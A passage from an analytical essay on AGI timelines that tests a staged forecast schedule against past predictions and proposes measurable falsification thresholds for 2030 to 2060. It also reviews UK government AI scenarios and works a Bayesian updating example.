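For the years to 2030, the record of past forecasts justifies expecting AI to master tasks with checkable answers much sooner than most forecasters say. It gives less reason to change the restated first stage, which concerns dependable unsupervised work in most occupations. Nobody has scored forecasts of such work, and the failed predictions about radiologists and agents suggest that AI can do well on tests years before it can work dependably without supervision.

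The 2040 date for routine use of AI across industry does not need correcting yet. Gizmodo reports that experts expect AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. The share was 6.3% in spring 2026, and if it kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach about 18% at the end of 2030.

The recent misses are a reason to give more weight to AGI dates before 2040. The expert panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039 and about a 43% chance by 2053. If AGI takes only half as long as the panel expects, the chance by the end of 2039 rises to about 43%. Weighting these two possibilities equally gives 32%. A bigger correction would be hard to defend, because the underestimates were mostly about mathematics and programming, while Simon and Good were far too early about human-level AI itself.

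There is almost no track record for judging forecasts that reach beyond 2060. Good's forecast covered 35 years, the same distance as from 2025 to 2060, and Turing's covered 50. Both failed, but two forecasts from the first decades of computing don't justify moving a date earlier or later. The last stage deserves very little weight in decisions made now.

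## What would falsify each stage

To test a stage of the schedule, we need a fixed definition, a date, a measure that someone will publish, and a result on which rival views differ. The schedule gives dates but little else, so most of its claims need more precise wording before anyone can check them.

### What a fair test needs

Without a fixed definition of AGI, two people could look at the same AI in 2030 and disagree about whether the schedule had failed. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning guide for UK officials, defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. AI reaches roughly that level by 2030 in three of the guide's five scenarios, but it comes close to the expert panel's much higher standard in only one of them.

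Questions about physical work are easy to word badly. In 2020 and 2021, experts estimated that 47% of the time people spend washing dishes could be automated within ten years, according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. It is unclear what a robot would have to do to prove them right, especially as dishwashers already exist. A clearer test would require a robot to clear a table, load the dishwasher and put everything away in a kitchen it had never seen, in 95 of 100 attempts.

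Published measures also become less useful as models approach the top score. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which most leading models clustered in the high 80s. Someone who followed only that score would have declared a plateau in 2023.

A forecaster can also set a target too low. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel expected AI to score 33% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score on one quarterly set of them soon after the survey closed. That set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven points.

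The hardest part of testing these forecasts is finding a question on which the rival views predict different results. The panel's median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2030 but AGI only in 2050, so success on those tasks would hardly change that forecast. Epoch AI explains that some people expect AGI late because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it, even if they expect scores to rise quickly. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil.

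Even a very surprising result may settle little if nobody has said beforehand what it would imply. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so the predicted event happened 14 years before the deadline. But someone who expects AGI in 2050 can reply that AI was always going to succeed in mathematics before other fields.

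The remedy is to ask forecasters in advance which results would change their minds. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute did this in a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if AI achieved certain hypothetical results in tests of its research ability. If someone's forecast is the same whatever the result, the test can't change that person's mind.

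The slow-adoption view is also difficult to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "a very weak claim" and accept that many readers find it almost tautological, because it mainly describes how technologies spread rather than listing their effects. Narayanan's slides do match each step with a type of evidence: benchmarks for new methods, studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for reorganised work. A sudden surge in output soon after a new system's release could therefore refute a claim about adoption, but a test score couldn't.

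### Repairing "AGI prototypes or a plateau"

The schedule is right if AGI appears in 2055, but also if AI stops improving in 2045 and AGI never arrives. After 2040, it fails only if AI keeps improving past 2060 without reaching AGI, and even then a defender could call the slow improvement a plateau or the best system a prototype.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* makes the opposite complaint about the expert panel, objecting that respondents could choose only slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030, not stagnation. A survey question should cover every possible outcome, but a forecast has to rule some out to be falsifiable.

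The terms "prototype" and "plateau" first need definitions. A prototype could be any system that meets the panel's standard for desk work, whatever it costs to run and whether or not anyone sells it. A plateau could be five years in which the 80% time horizon less than doubles, measured on tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement. The time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, so a plateau would require progress to be at least 15 times slower.

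Adding probabilities to the schedule makes it a forecast that can fail. The first column of figures below illustrates one possible reading of the schedule. The second comes from spreading the panel's rough overall chances evenly between 2050 and 2065.

| | Schedule with probabilities | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2040 | 10% | 20% |
| AGI from 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 33% |
| No AGI by the end of 2060 | 40% | 47% |

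AGI is twice as likely to arrive in 2032 under the panel's forecast as under the schedule, so its arrival that year would favour the panel two to one. Arrival in 2052 would favour the schedule three to two.

Adding a condition could also work. For example, the schedule could predict a prototype AGI by 2060 if training compute at least doubles every year through the 2030s, making it about 1,000 times larger, and a plateau if compute grows more slowly. The forecast would be wrong if compute grew that fast and AGI didn't arrive by then, or if AGI arrived despite slower growth. A long agreed pause would have to void the forecast.

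### Tests for 2030 to 2060

Each row below gives a result that would count against one of the schedule's assumptions. The thresholds are judgements based on the trends and forecasts described earlier. When an assumption holds up, that usually supports the gradual view.

| By the end of | Assumption | Evidence against it | Threshold | Who measures it | View that gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | AI can't do most desk work unsupervised | AI completes paid projects to clients' standards | 90% of Remote Labor Index projects | Center for AI Safety | Fast |
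| 2030 | AI speeds up AI research only modestly | AI does most of the research, and progress accelerates | Over 50% of research, and four times the 2024–25 pace | AI companies and METR | Fast |
| 2030 | Firms use AI only for separate tasks | AI helps with most work | 50% of US work hours | National survey of workers | Fast |
| 2039 | Nobody builds AGI before 2040 | Experts agree that AGI exists | Over half of the expert panel | Forecasting Research Institute | Fast |
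| 2040 | Most industries use general-purpose AI routinely | Most industries do most work without it | Under 50% of work hours in over half of industries | National survey of workers | Slow adoption or plateau |
| 2040 | Robots lag far behind AI at desk work | Robots that can switch between jobs are common | 100 million in paid use | International Federation of Robotics | Fast |
| 2040 | AI raises growth gradually | Growth explodes | US growth of 10% for three years running | Bureau of Economic Analysis | Fast |
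| 2050 | AI keeps improving towards AGI | AI hardly improves for years | 80% time horizon less than doubles from 2045 to 2050 | METR or a successor | Plateau |
| 2050 | Deeper use of AI raises output | Growth stays ordinary | US growth under 2% a year in the 2040s | Bureau of Economic Analysis | Slow adoption if AGI exists, otherwise plateau |
| 2060 | AGI follows if compute keeps growing | No prototype despite ample compute | Compute doubled yearly in the 2030s, and no system meets the panel's desk-work standard | Epoch AI and an expert panel | Plateau |
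| 2060 | AGI needs years to change an economy | Output surges soon after AGI | US output doubles within five years of a prototype | Bureau of Economic Analysis | Fast |

Some of the groups making these measurements may not last. The expert panel is only a three-year project, according to Aigazine, so someone else may have to ask the AGI question in 2039.

Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise scenarios with late AGI if AI can complete multiweek software projects autonomously, or if it substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. The research row builds on the second trigger. Sarma and colleagues give no deadline for either trigger and no success rate for the first.

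AI may meet the first trigger soon. It already succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person a week, so one more doubling of this time horizon would bring it to two weeks. If the trigger requires 80% success on 80-hour tasks, AI would meet it around the end of 2027 with the time horizon doubling every four months, or in early 2029 with a doubling every seven months.

The second could also be close. Even if the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads grew only linearly, it would pass half in early 2027. But Claude would be leading that research under human supervision, so passing half wouldn't mean the research was automated.

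Automating half of AI research would at most double its speed, because people would still have to do the other half. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is already close to twice as fast. The table therefore also requires progress to be four times as fast. If nothing else sped up the work, AI would have to take over at least three-quarters of it to reach that pace.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and outgrown many benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, and people often dispute what a result means. Their own early 2026 summary, which placed leading models well below experts on FrontierMath, was out of date by September, when the best score had reached 94%. But forecasters can still use a threshold to update their probabilities, even if it doesn't commit a government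 to act.

The output rows are separate from the AGI row because achieving AGI would not settle how it affects the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected American growth of 2.5% a year, while typical official and private forecasts range from 1.7% to 2.0%. Experts expected about 4% if AI progressed rapidly. They disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

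Growth of 10% for three years would therefore be far outside most forecasts, though the economist Anton Korinek has published scenarios that reach 18%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. The table has no output test for 2030 because ordinary economic swings could easily hide a small effect. In the modest scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by then.

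Employment would be a poor test on its own. Experts expect the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI advances rapidly, but they attribute only about half of the fall to AI. Even if the share fell to 55%, researchers would still have to work out how much of the change came from an ageing population.

The robot test counts only machines that can switch between jobs. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* finds that robots in commercial use do simpler tasks, such as warehouse picking and delivery, where purpose-built systems already work well. Humanoid shipments could rise long before the robots are useful. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, but buyers may want many of them for research or display.

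A low robot count would prove less than a high one. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks. Demand would be almost unlimited, but companies can't copy robots as they copy software, so there could be only ten million capable robots in 2040 because factories hadn't had time to build more.

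### The UK government's scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science describes three paths AI's abilities could take and builds five scenarios on them. It assigns no probabilities, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little expert agreement on which path is most likely.

| | Ability in 2030 | Tasks AI can complete in its best fields | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Days of human work | Repetitive jobs in controlled places |
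| Progress continues | As good as an average person at most cognitive tasks | A month or longer | Some varied jobs, mainly in industry |
| Progress takes off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Any length | Complex jobs in many industries |

The guide leaves officials to decide what to measure to tell which future they are moving towards, and it sets no thresholds. Task length is the most promising indicator, because it differs clearly across the three paths and METR already measures it. The share of code that AI writes would not distinguish the paths, since AI writes nearly all code even on the slow one.

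Tests of AI's abilities also can't distinguish between all the scenarios. In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. Unemployment stays stable in the first because people remain involved in most work, but reaches recession levels in the second because firms replace them. Officials would have to watch the labour market to tell which scenario they were in. Growth in the first might not look remarkable either, since the economy could expand by up to a third over the 2030s, or only about 2.9% a year.

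The choice of scenarios can also leave out a possible outcome. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the guide, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only the three scenarios in which progress continues or takes off. Those scenarios are useful for checking whether hospitals could cope with advanced AI, but staff who used only this version would have no scenario for a slowdown.

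### The first stage so far

As originally worded, the first stage has already failed. The schedule was that narrow systems would be typical of the period, and they aren't, although they have kept improving, as AI for reading mammograms has.

Its claim about industry has held up better. Most firms that use AI still confine it to a few functions, and if current trends continue, AI would help with less than a fifth of American work hours at the end of 2030.

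The restated claim, that AI won't do dependable unsupervised work across most occupations, is still open. In the scenario where progress slows, AI still needs people to step in occasionally in 2030, so the claim would hold. If progress continues, errors become rare and AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, which would probably refute the claim.

The Remote Labor Index is the best published test of this claim, but its projects are mostly visual or audio work. A high score would count against the claim without refuting it for accountants or claims handlers. A fuller test, which nobody has promised to run, would repeat the ratings by Mertens and colleagues. It would refute the claim if workers accepted at least 99% of AI's results without corrections in more than half of occupations.

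### What AGI by 2030, or its absence, would change

Suppose a forecaster gives the fast view a weight of 40%, the gradual view 40% and the plateau view 20%. These numbers are illustrative, and the slow-adoption view is left out because it doesn't give a date for AGI. The forecaster also estimates the probability that AGI will not exist by the end of 2030 if each view is correct.

To update, she multiplies each view's starting weight by the chance of what happened under that view, then divides each result by their total so that the new weights add up to 100%.

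| | Fast | Gradual | Plateau | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Chance of no AGI by the end of 2030 | 15% | 90% | 100% | – |
| Weight × chance | 6% | 36% | 20% | 62% |
| **New weight if there is no AGI** | **10%** | **58%** | **32%** | **100%** |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | 85% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Weight × chance | 34% | 4% | 0% | 38% |
| **New weight if there is AGI** | **89%** | **11%** | **0%** | **100%** |

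Either result would change her beliefs a lot. The totals also imply that she started with a 38% chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2030. If she finds that too high, she should give the fast view less weight or make its dates less definite.

The 15% suits people who expect AGI in 2027 or 2028. Someone who holds the fast view but expects AGI around 2032 might put the chance of no AGI by the end of 2030 at 60%. With that figure, reaching the end of 2030 without AGI would lower the probability of the fast view only from 40% to 30%. That version of the fast view would be wrong if AGI still had not arrived by the start of 2035.

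The 0% for the plateau view is too confident, because no later evidence can raise a view's weight once it reaches zero. Changing the 0% to 1%, perhaps to allow for a dispute over whether the system qualified as AGI, would leave the plateau view with a weight of about 0.5% after AGI arrived.

A deliberate pause would weaken the test, because even the fast view would then predict no AGI by 2030. She also can't apply the same method to every row of the table of tests as if each were separate evidence, because a better model could raise both the time horizon and the Remote Labor Index score. Counting those as two separate successes would make her far too confident in the fast view.
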